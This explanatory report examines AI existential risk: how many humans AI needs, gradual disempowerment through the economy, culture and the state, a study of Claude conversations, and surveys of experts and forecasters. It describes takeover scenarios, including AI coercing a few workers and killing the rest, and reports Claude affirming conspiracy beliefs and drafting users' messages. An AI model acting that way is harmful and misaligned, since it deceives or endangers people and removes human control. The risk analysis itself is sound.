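The number of people needed to keep AI running may fall far below today's level before it reaches zero. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, though nobody has counted them. She would like researchers to track the number so that they could see AI's dependence on people shrinking long before it disappeared.

Suppose AI depends on the work of 50 million people today. Automating 99% of that work would leave 500,000 people, and automating 99.99% would leave 5,000. Lee doesn't find it plausible that only thousands would be enough, mainly because the remaining tasks are so spread out. Keeping one person on call around the clock takes about five people, so 10,000 mines, factories and power stations would need about 50,000 people, even if each site had only an hour of work a day.

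An AI that depended on tens of millions of workers would also need the farmers, doctors and teachers who support them, so it would have to keep much of civilization going. If it needed only a few thousand workers, they could live in a handful of guarded towns. Cotra worries that the AI could then get by with a small number of people it had coerced or who had willingly taken its side. Killing everyone else would no longer be suicidal for the AI, and it could replace the remaining workers later. Each of those workers would be harder to replace than a worker is today, so a strike would do more damage, but the AI could also watch them all more easily.

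The workers might not need much skill. In the debate, Cotra described people doing unskilled physical work while wearing head cameras and earpieces, with an AI telling them what to do. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people can, though he believes it would take tens of millions of workers and hopes they wouldn't put up with it. AI-directed human labour is also the first phase of the industrial explosion that Davidson and MacAskill describe. It would weaken specialists' bargaining power, since the AI could replace a striking engineer with anyone who followed instructions. Some work would still take practice, because someone who hears perfect instructions for welding a pipe will still weld it badly the first few times.

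### The route through biological or molecular machines

AI might also become self-sufficient without large numbers of robots. Cotra can imagine a superintelligence directing laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. In her January post, she suggested that AI might eventually run inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines that copy themselves within hours, using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. On the LessWrong forum, a reader of *The industrial explosion* proposed breeding something like fruit flies, which can double their total mass every one to three days, and merging them into larger "biorobots" that could build ordinary factories.

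Living things show that machines can copy themselves from common materials without a worldwide supply chain. But nobody has made an organism that can manufacture a chip or run an AI model, and even organisms that multiply quickly need food. If a kilogram of flies doubled every two days, it would become about 1,000 tonnes in 40 days, and the flies would need an enormous amount of food long before then.

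We can't use trends in robot shipments to estimate how likely AI is to invent technology that soon lets it run without people. Cotra finds this hard to rule out, because she thinks AI far more intelligent than the best human scientists might quickly discover radically new technology. Lee agrees that enough intelligent AI would probably find a way, but he thinks it could take decades.

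## Losing influence gradually, without a takeover

AI could make most people unnecessary long before it could run without anyone. Cotra worries that it might need only a few thousand workers, in which case the electricity would stay on even if everyone else went on strike. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their future this way, through many ordinary decisions to let AI do a job.

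The argument starts with why governments, companies and other institutions mostly serve people today. People can vote and choose what to buy. Institutions also need people to work, pay taxes, fight in the army and watch films. If a government let its people starve, it would soon have no taxpayers or soldiers, so even leaders who don't care about their people have a reason to feed them. This need is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

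If AI did the work, institutions would have less reason to give people what they want. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and that AI might pursue those rewards more effectively. For example, a gambling company earns more if its customers can't stop playing. An AI that designed its games might learn faster than human designers how to keep customers playing. It would also replace the designers who might have felt uneasy about doing this.

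### The economy

Paid work gives people influence over companies, because workers can quit and companies compete for the money they spend. Kulveit and colleagues report that about 60% of US economic output goes to workers. If AI did the same work for less, much of that money would go to whoever owned the AI, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want to buy.

A haulage company might replace its drivers with AI because a competitor has already done so. Later it replaces the people who plan the routes, and then the managers, because waiting for a person to approve each plan takes half a day. Each decision saves money and looks sensible. In the end, a human still owns the company but doesn't know the reasons for its decisions.

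Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. If output grew 1,000-fold while the share people control fell from 100% to 1%, they would be ten times richer, but 99% of the economy would no longer respond to what they wanted. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer get what they need to live. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* models absolute disempowerment as a sequence in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their paid jobs, and they can't afford basic necessities.

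### Culture

Until recently, only people could write songs, spread rumours or start religions. This put a loose limit on how harmful a culture could become, since an idea that ruins everyone who believes it tends to lose the people who would spread it. AI can now produce stories, news and arguments in enormous quantities, and it can act as a companion. A company that trained an AI companion to keep users talking might produce one that users preferred to their friends, even if nobody at the company wanted to isolate them.

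Culture also shapes what people want. If AI produced most of what people read and watched, they might come to believe that handing decisions to AI was wise or kind, and then vote for it.

However, people would still choose what to watch, and many would probably prefer material that took their side, which might not cost much to make. If a small budget were enough to make something nearly as engaging as possible, a group with 1% of the money could compete with one with the other 99%. The persuasion experiments described earlier also found that most of the effect of a single conversation with AI wore off within months, though they didn't test a companion that talks to someone every day for years.

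### The state

Governments need money from taxpayers, work from officials and obedience from soldiers. Soldiers sometimes refuse orders to fire on a crowd, and officials can resign or tell a newspaper what is going on. Machines might do these jobs more efficiently and with less corruption, but replacing people with them would remove this informal check on rulers.

Elections could continue even as people lost influence. Politicians might rely on AI systems to recommend new laws, draft them, and explain existing ones. If most tax revenue came from a few AI companies, politicians would also have good reason to worry more about those companies than about voters.

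### How one loss leads to another

People who lose power in one part of life usually fight back using power they have in another. Workers who lose their jobs can vote for a party that promises to help them, and citizens with a bad government can strike or stop paying taxes. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could weaken all these kinds of power at once.

Suppose automation puts a third of a country's workers out of work. Unions lose members and money, and income tax brings in less, so the government relies more on taxing AI companies. The companies ask for looser rules and threaten to move abroad if they don't get them. The government agrees, and automation speeds up. By then the public gets most of its news from AI systems that the same companies run, and it hears a lot about the benefits of the new rules and little about the people who lost their jobs.

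People could lose influence this way without a hostile AI or a secret plan, even if every AI system did what its owner asked, just as a traffic jam can form when everyone is driving well. A misaligned AI could also make things worse, and a society that already relied on AI for everything would probably find a takeover harder to resist.

### Evidence from wages and oil

The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is a useful measure of how much the economy still needs people. It is about 60% in the United States, so the economy there needs them a great deal. But a fall wouldn't necessarily make workers poorer. If the share fell from 60% to 6% while output grew tenfold, workers would receive the same total as before. The labour share also doesn't measure who makes the decisions, and it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Most measures of it in the United States had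 declined somewhat before ChatGPT was released.

Kulveit and colleagues draw political evidence from "rentier states", which fund themselves from resources such as oil instead of taxing their people. Such governments can ignore their citizens more easily, and many are undemocratic. Political scientists disagree about how much of this is due to oil, since some of these countries had authoritarian rulers before they had oil money. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is one. This suggests that good institutions can survive when a government comes to depend less on taxpayers, at least if they are strong beforehand.

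Rentier states also don't usually let their citizens starve. Qataris pay no income tax and receive generous public services, though they have little say in who governs them. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar and have even less say. This is a problem for the argument, because these workers are essential to the economy and still have very little power, as enslaved people and serfs did in the past. Being needed gives people some leverage, but they also have to be able to refuse to work.

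### Anthropic's study of real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that people were already giving up their own judgement to AI. Two of its four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, using AI to sort and rate them so that no researcher had to read anyone's messages.

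Researchers looked for conversations with Claude that could leave people with false beliefs, replace their values with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. In severe cases, Claude agreed with users who believed they were the target of a conspiracy, or repeatedly wrote messages for users to send to romantic partners.

| What the conversation could distort | How often it was severe |
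|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates measure potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone did next. The researchers found signs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs, and signs in about 1 in 5,600 that they had acted against their values. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude later said things like "it wasn't me." The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret taking advice don't always come back to say so.

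The ratings are somewhat rough. Sharma and colleagues report that the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, and a one-level difference could turn "mild" into "moderate". The study also did not compare Claude with human advisers, and friends also tell people what they want to hear.

Most importantly for gradual disempowerment, users gave more approval than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their values, but stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs. A company that trained its AI to win approval could therefore encourage dependence without meaning to. Anthropic also found that such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among those that users chose to rate, but it couldn't tell whether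 the AI, the users or their habits had changed.

The study concerns individuals, so its results don't measure humanity's collective influence. It defines people as empowered if they have accurate beliefs and act on their own values, even if nothing they do affects the government. Everyone in a society could meet this definition after the society had lost control of its future.

Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link between the two. Before AI replaces people, those who work with AI will probably outcompete those who don't. If their work reflects the AI's values more than their own, important decisions could drift away from what people want while people still appear to be making them. For example, thousands of residents might ask an AI to write their objections to cutting down a forest. If the letters don't quite say what the residents think, officials will misunderstand the residents'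 views even if they read every letter.

### Votes, property and law

One objection is that people would still own the companies, elect the governments and be protected by the law. Most shareholders today have little idea how their companies work, but they still receive the profits. People could also have AI systems invest for them, so they wouldn't need to understand the new economy to benefit from it.

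On the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, imagined a small group of humans who own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times as large as today's economy, but produce nothing and decide nothing. He compared them to a king who owns everything on paper and ends up as a figurehead. He thinks their property rights might well survive, but doesn't take that for granted.

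The comparison with kings fits the result of losing influence gradually better than the process. In England, Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. If AI had to beat people in a similar struggle, that would be much closer to a takeover. But the example shows that someone can keep a title, a palace and a legal claim to power long after losing the power itself.

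Property would also matter more than it does now, because people who lost their savings couldn't go back to work, as they usually can today. People living entirely on investments would depend completely on the state to protect those investments, and they would have little to offer it in return.

### Would aligned AI protect people?

AI that did what people wanted could warn them that they were losing influence and help them respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay critical of the paper, argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could even be very good, because humans are often selfish and incompetent, and a better decision-maker might give them more control over what happens to them. The essay's guess is that the paper's scenarios are about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

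This is a strong objection to versions of the argument that treat delegation itself as a loss. Someone who hires a good lawyer gives up many decisions but is more likely to get what they want, and they keep control because they can fire the lawyer.

Aligned AI might not be aligned with the right people. A company's AI would presumably serve the company, and a government's AI would serve the government. A citizen's AI could warn its owner about both, but it might have less computing power and no access to their plans. Good advice also doesn't solve every coordination problem. AI advisers could warn ten countries that they were automating too fast, and each country might still keep going because it expected the other nine to.

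Disempowerment needs a careful definition because power could become concentrated in a few people. If twelve people controlled every AI system, almost everyone else would have lost their influence, but humans would still be deciding humanity's future. Many routes that begin with ordinary people becoming unnecessary might end this way, and for the other eight billion people the result could differ little from losing control to AI.

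### Competition and earlier machines

Competition often works in people's favour because people have things that companies and countries want. Companies that treat customers badly lose them, and countries that are pleasant to live in attract skilled workers. The same pressure could reward AI systems that are good for people, but only while companies and countries still need what people offer. If an automated company made 95% of its sales to other automated companies, it could lose every human customer and still do well. A country that insisted on human judges and generals might fall behind one that gave those jobs to AI.

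Earlier machines usually raised wages in the long run, even though they destroyed many jobs. Tractors replaced most farm workers, whose children found better-paid work in factories and offices. New machines made people more productive at the work machines couldn't do, and there was still plenty of that work. This history is reassuring as long as AI leaves people something valuable to do. If AI could also do the new jobs, and do them for less, people would have no other work to move into. Horses were in this position when engines arrived. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules early in the twentieth century and about 3 million by 1960.

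Wages could even rise until shortly before they collapsed. If AI did 19 of the 20 tasks in making a product, companies might pay people very well to do the last one, because the product couldn't be finished without it. Once AI could do that task too, companies would have no reason to keep paying those wages. A decade of good pay would therefore be weak evidence that the danger had passed. Unlike the horses that engines replaced, people can also vote, buy shares and write laws, at least to begin with.

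### People may fight back

The Prague philosopher Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that scenarios like this one leave out conflict. He says they include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people can decide not to walk through.

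Jedlička expects people to react to what they think AI will do as well as to what it does, and he thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from those expectations. A rumour that a bank will fail can lead customers to withdraw their money, which can make even a sound bank fail. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to take everyone's job could produce strikes, bans or new political movements years before AI could do those jobs. Jedlička calls such a sudden break a "social singularity".

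This is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as the natural result of current trends, but it doesn't show who would win. A movement might achieve a great deal if it started while employers still needed its members. If it started after most of them had lost their jobs, it would have little leverage, even with many angry people.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people could deal with the problems as they emerge. A slow decline gives people more time to respond than a sudden attack. But if they also have less power to respond each year, waiting for clear proof could be a mistake.

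### Is the endpoint too vague to test?

If humanity lost its influence gradually, nobody could name the day it happened, and a critic could reasonably object that no observation would ever prove the theory wrong. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales asks what it means for AI to have power and for humanity to have lost it, and what would have to be true for one to lead to the other. Philosophers often distinguish "power over" others, such as a boss's ability to give orders, from "power to" do something, such as cure a disease. People could gain a lot of power to do things with AI's help while AI gained power over them, so one could describe the same society as either more or less empowered.

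We can make the idea more testable by asking about particular decisions. For example, if a parliament wanted to change how an AI system allocated hospital beds, could it understand the current rules, order a change and check that the change had happened? Researchers could ask the same about taxes, policing and electricity, and repeat the questions every few years. The answers wouldn't prove that a loss of influence was permanent, but steady improvement would count against the theory.

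### Living on a wage below the cost of food

The principle of comparative advantage gives economists a reason to expect that people could always find something to sell. It holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. For example, a person who cleans rooms could gain from trading with a robot that makes machine parts, even if the robot is better at both jobs.

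| | Parts made in a day | Rooms cleaned in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 100 | 100 |
| Person | 1 | 5 |

The robot is better than the person at both cleaning rooms and making parts, but its owner can still gain by paying the person to clean. In the time it takes to clean a room, the robot could make one part, while the person could make only a fifth of a part. If the owner pays 0.6 parts a room, the person cleans five rooms a day and earns 3 parts, instead of the 1 part they could have made alone. The owner pays those 3 parts but gets 5 more from the robot, which makes parts instead of cleaning. Each of them is better off by 2 parts a day.

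Now suppose that food and a place to live cost 10 parts a day. The person gains from the trade but is still 7 parts short of what they need to live. Bargaining harder wouldn't close the gap, because the owner would never pay more than the 5 parts it would cost to have the robot do the work. If heating, lighting and supervising a workplace for humans cost more than 2 parts a day, the robot would be cheaper, and the owner might not hire the person at all. Comparative advantage can make trade worthwhile without guaranteeing a wage that anyone can survive on.

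AI would also make many things cheaper, perhaps including food. Suppose that 8 of the 10 parts that living costs each day pay for work, such as harvesting and building, and the other 2 pay for land. If automation cut the cost of the work to 1 part, living would cost 3 parts a day, which the person could just afford. But AI companies would want land too, for solar panels, factories and data centres. If their demand pushed the price of land up fivefold, living would cost 11 parts a day, more than before automation. The outcome depends heavily on how much land and energy the machines use, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story about solar panels and crops.

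### Ownership and redistribution

The person in the example could make up the missing 7 parts a day with income from shares or land. At a return of 5% a year, this would take savings worth about 14 years of living expenses. Some people have that much, but billions have almost nothing, so most of humanity would need help from a government, a charity or someone else who owned more.

The help could be very cheap. If giving everyone a comfortable life took as much as the whole world produces today, an economy 1,000 times as large could pay for it with 0.1% of its output. Duvenaud grants that keeping people alive would cost little. Societies already support many people who can't sell their labour, including young children and people with severe disabilities. But most of them have relatives or other voters who care about them and have power of their own. If those relatives and voters had no power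 either, everyone would depend on the goodwill of whoever or whatever was in charge.

Kulveit and colleagues titled the version they published at a machine-learning conference *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Existential risk includes permanent loss of control, so the title isn't a prediction that everyone will die, though they do think people might eventually be unable to feed themselves. The blog post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* goes further and says humans would be unlikely to survive for long.

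Extinction would require more than people losing their economic value. Resources would also have to become so scarce, or competition so fierce, that nobody spared even a tiny share for people. This could happen if AI-run companies or states were fighting for every bit of land and energy, which is also one of the cases in which Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill people. Without such a struggle, it seems more likely that people would survive as well-kept dependants. The argument therefore supports disempowerment much more strongly than extinction.

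### What would make the loss permanent

Groups without power have often gained it later, as when workers won the vote in many countries and colonies won independence. They often did so by striking, boycotting goods or refusing to fight, which works because others depend on the people who use these methods. If AI did the work and the fighting, people might have no similar way to recover the influence they had lost. AI's dependence on humans for physical work, described earlier, would protect people only while it lasted.

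Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself disempower people permanently, because they may keep effective rights to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Suppose AI has run a country's food supply for 30 years and parliament votes to take it back. The vote would have little effect if the system could ignore it, or if AI-run police wouldn't enforce it. Even if the system obeyed, the people who knew how to run warehouses and deliveries would have retired or died. A failed handover could leave cities hungry within days, so members of parliament might vote to keep the AI even if they hated it.

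Competition between countries could make it even harder for people to regain influence. If one country went back to human managers while its rivals kept using AI, it might become poorer and less able to defend itself. Its people might therefore decide against the change year after year, even if they wanted their influence back and still had the legal right to it.

A country could use regular drills to test whether people could still take back the work it had handed to AI. If human staff ran the food system without AI for a week every year, for example, their mistakes would show which skills were disappearing while there were still people who could teach them.

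## Surveys of experts and forecasters

The best-known surveys of AI researchers ask about extinction and permanent disempowerment in a single question. Someone who expects people to live on comfortably as dependants of AI can therefore give the same answer as someone who expects everyone to die. Other studies ask about extinction alone, or about disasters that most of humanity would survive. Some of the apparent contradictions between the results are due to these differences in the questions.

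### What AI Impacts asked researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023, it got answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). It asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents got a variation on this question.

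| Version of the question | Median | Mean | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |
| Human inability to control future AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |

The median answer to the question about losing control was twice as high as the median answer to the general question. This is odd, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. A war fought with AI weapons would be another. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

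The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes that researchers' answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 100%. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, which gave the 10% figure. This is hardly independent evidence, since the models learned from human writing, which probably included reports of these surveys. The researchers' median of 5% also doesn't confirm Carlsmith's similar figure, because his covered only disempowerment by power-seeking AI before 2070.

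AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the analysis covered 1,580 respondents. The median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%.

The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% overstates the change in opinion. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few of them change their minds. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred had said 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%. The answers were 21 months old when they were published, so they can't reflect the Hugging Face attack or anything else that happened in 2026.

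The survey's questions about timing show that wording can change the answers a lot. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. Jobs are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 56 years apart. Portfolio.hu reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why. If a change of wording can move a forecast by half a century, the difference between 5% and 10% deserves little weight.

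### Who answers

Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted for the latest survey replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to do so. In the 2023 survey, about 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of disaster. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online summary of the 2023 results, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calculated that if such researchers were three times as likely to reply as others, the true share would be only about 20%. The same correction would cut the share in the latest survey from 51% to about 26%, which is still a quarter of the field.

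Nobody knows how large this bias is, but there is at least one documented case of it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods. She may be right, but good methods can't reveal the opinions of the nine in ten who didn't reply. The researchers who ran the latest survey also think it underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the venues it draws on.

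Results can depend heavily on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered a slightly altered version of the general question before a public event about existential risk. Their mean answer was 50.5%, and their median was between 40% and 60%. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried about existential risk than most.

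Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them, without suggesting answers. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, Portfolio.hu reports. This is compatible with AI Impacts' results, because someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about fake news. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were seriously concerned that AI would make false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

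### Superforecasters and AI experts

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about human extinction separately from lesser disasters. It recruited 80 experts on various dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, often about politics and economics. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. The institute counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

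It also asked about an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The superforecasters put the probability at 2.1% and the AI experts at 12%. Both groups thought such a catastrophe was several times as likely as extinction, so quoting these figures as extinction forecasts would greatly overstate both groups' estimates of that risk.

The tournament gave participants months to discuss their reasons, but the groups' forecasts stayed far apart. The institute then ran a smaller experiment, published in 2024, in which 11 people who were worried about AI debated at length with 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Neither side moved much towards the other. By the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity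 would never recover.

Both the sceptics and the worried group thought it very likely that people would build AI better than humans at most economically useful thinking by 2100. They disagreed more about what would happen next, and misunderstanding didn't fully explain the disagreement. The sceptics expected change to be slow enough for people to react, thought humanity would be very hard to wipe out, and wanted strong evidence before accepting anything so unprecedented. The worried group thought that creating something more intelligent than people was already a good reason to expect trouble.

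Some of the gap was about timing, as it is between Cotra and Lee. A sceptic who gave 0.12% for this century could still be worried about AI. When the institute extended the period to a thousand years and broadened the outcome to include very low well-being or a major fall in population, the sceptics gave 30% and the worried group 40%.

Participants also looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Both sides estimated how much each possible answer would change their forecasts. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between them by only about one point.

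### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between May and June 2026, it again asked about a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates of the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe, based on how fast AI improves before 2030.

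| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% in the bottom corner applies only if progress is rapid, and it isn't a forecast of extinction. Forecasters disagreed about whether a disaster would reach even the scale it refers to, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act first.

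Experts and superforecasters thought smaller disasters quite likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Superforecasters, who have the best forecasting records, thought such an event twice as likely as the public did, even though they have tended to give very low odds of extinction.

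Low thresholds also explain some alarming results in other surveys. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a loss of $100 billion, less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina, was enough to make an outcome "catastrophic". The 272 experts surveyed judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of such an outcome by 2030 if nothing changed.

### Where optimists and pessimists part ways

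The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues helps locate such disagreements. It covered 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The researchers used language models to compare each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one and identify the premises that conflicted, leaving out conflicts that would disappear if a more basic one were settled.

| Type of premise | Share of basic conflicts | Share expected from how often guests used it |
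|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The guests talked a lot about present facts but seldom disagreed about them. They also seldom disagreed about values. Koçak and colleagues point out that the institute's long debates led to the same conclusion, even though participants had plenty of time to raise any moral differences.

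The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for people. Another was that AI would advance faster than people could learn to oversee it. On the optimistic side, 10 speakers argued that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Others argued, like LeCun, that AI would have no drive to dominate. The underlying disagreement is about whether AI's makers can anticipate what it will do or will keep being surprised by its abilities and failures.

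A different objection is that AI can't cause extinction without robust physical support, such as power stations and chip factories. This objection is in some ways more useful than the two optimistic arguments above because engineers can investigate it. However, it doesn't apply to disasters that could outlast the AI, such as a released pathogen.

Koçak and colleagues hope that new evidence will gradually settle disagreements about causes and forecasts. The debates between the worried group and the sceptics suggest this could take a long time, since neither side expected anything it would learn by 2030 to do much to settle their disagreement.

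### Personal estimates

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly, but its summary changes the period to "this decade", which cuts ten years to about four. Other estimates cover different periods or assume different conditions, so the numbers can't sensibly be averaged. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions an estimate of about 50% with no time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and one from Marcus Williams of OpenAI of 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

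According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Irving gave his estimate in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, which found interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative. People inside the companies may know things that outsiders don't, but nobody has data on how often superintelligence kills everyone.

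Hinton called such estimates guesses in the remark that Axios reported. He later said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade didn't seem unreasonable, but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). The two remarks are consistent if he used the number to say that he is worried and can't rule out that outcome.

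### Forecasts nobody can check

We can test a weather forecaster by seeing whether it rains on about 10% of the days when they forecast a 10% chance. We can't test forecasts of human extinction this way, because it can happen only once and nobody would be left to check them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims have to be open to proof or disproof (Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). This is a fair complaint about a bare percentage, but less fair to an argument that also makes earlier predictions people can check, such as how soon AI will be able to run a power station.

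In predictions that have been checked, forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI reached it in 2025. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts have also repeatedly revised their forecast for when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one, eight years later.

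Someone who was wrong about mathematics may still be right about extinction, which also depends on what AI systems want and how people respond. But the experts on the institute's panel thought that rapid progress would raise the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 from 2% to 10%. If they have again underestimated the speed of progress, their own reasoning implies a higher risk than they would estimate without knowing how fast AI will improve. The tournament's record is less helpful for deciding whom to believe about extinction, because the institute later found that participants who feared extinction had been about as accurate in their short-term predictions as those who didn't.
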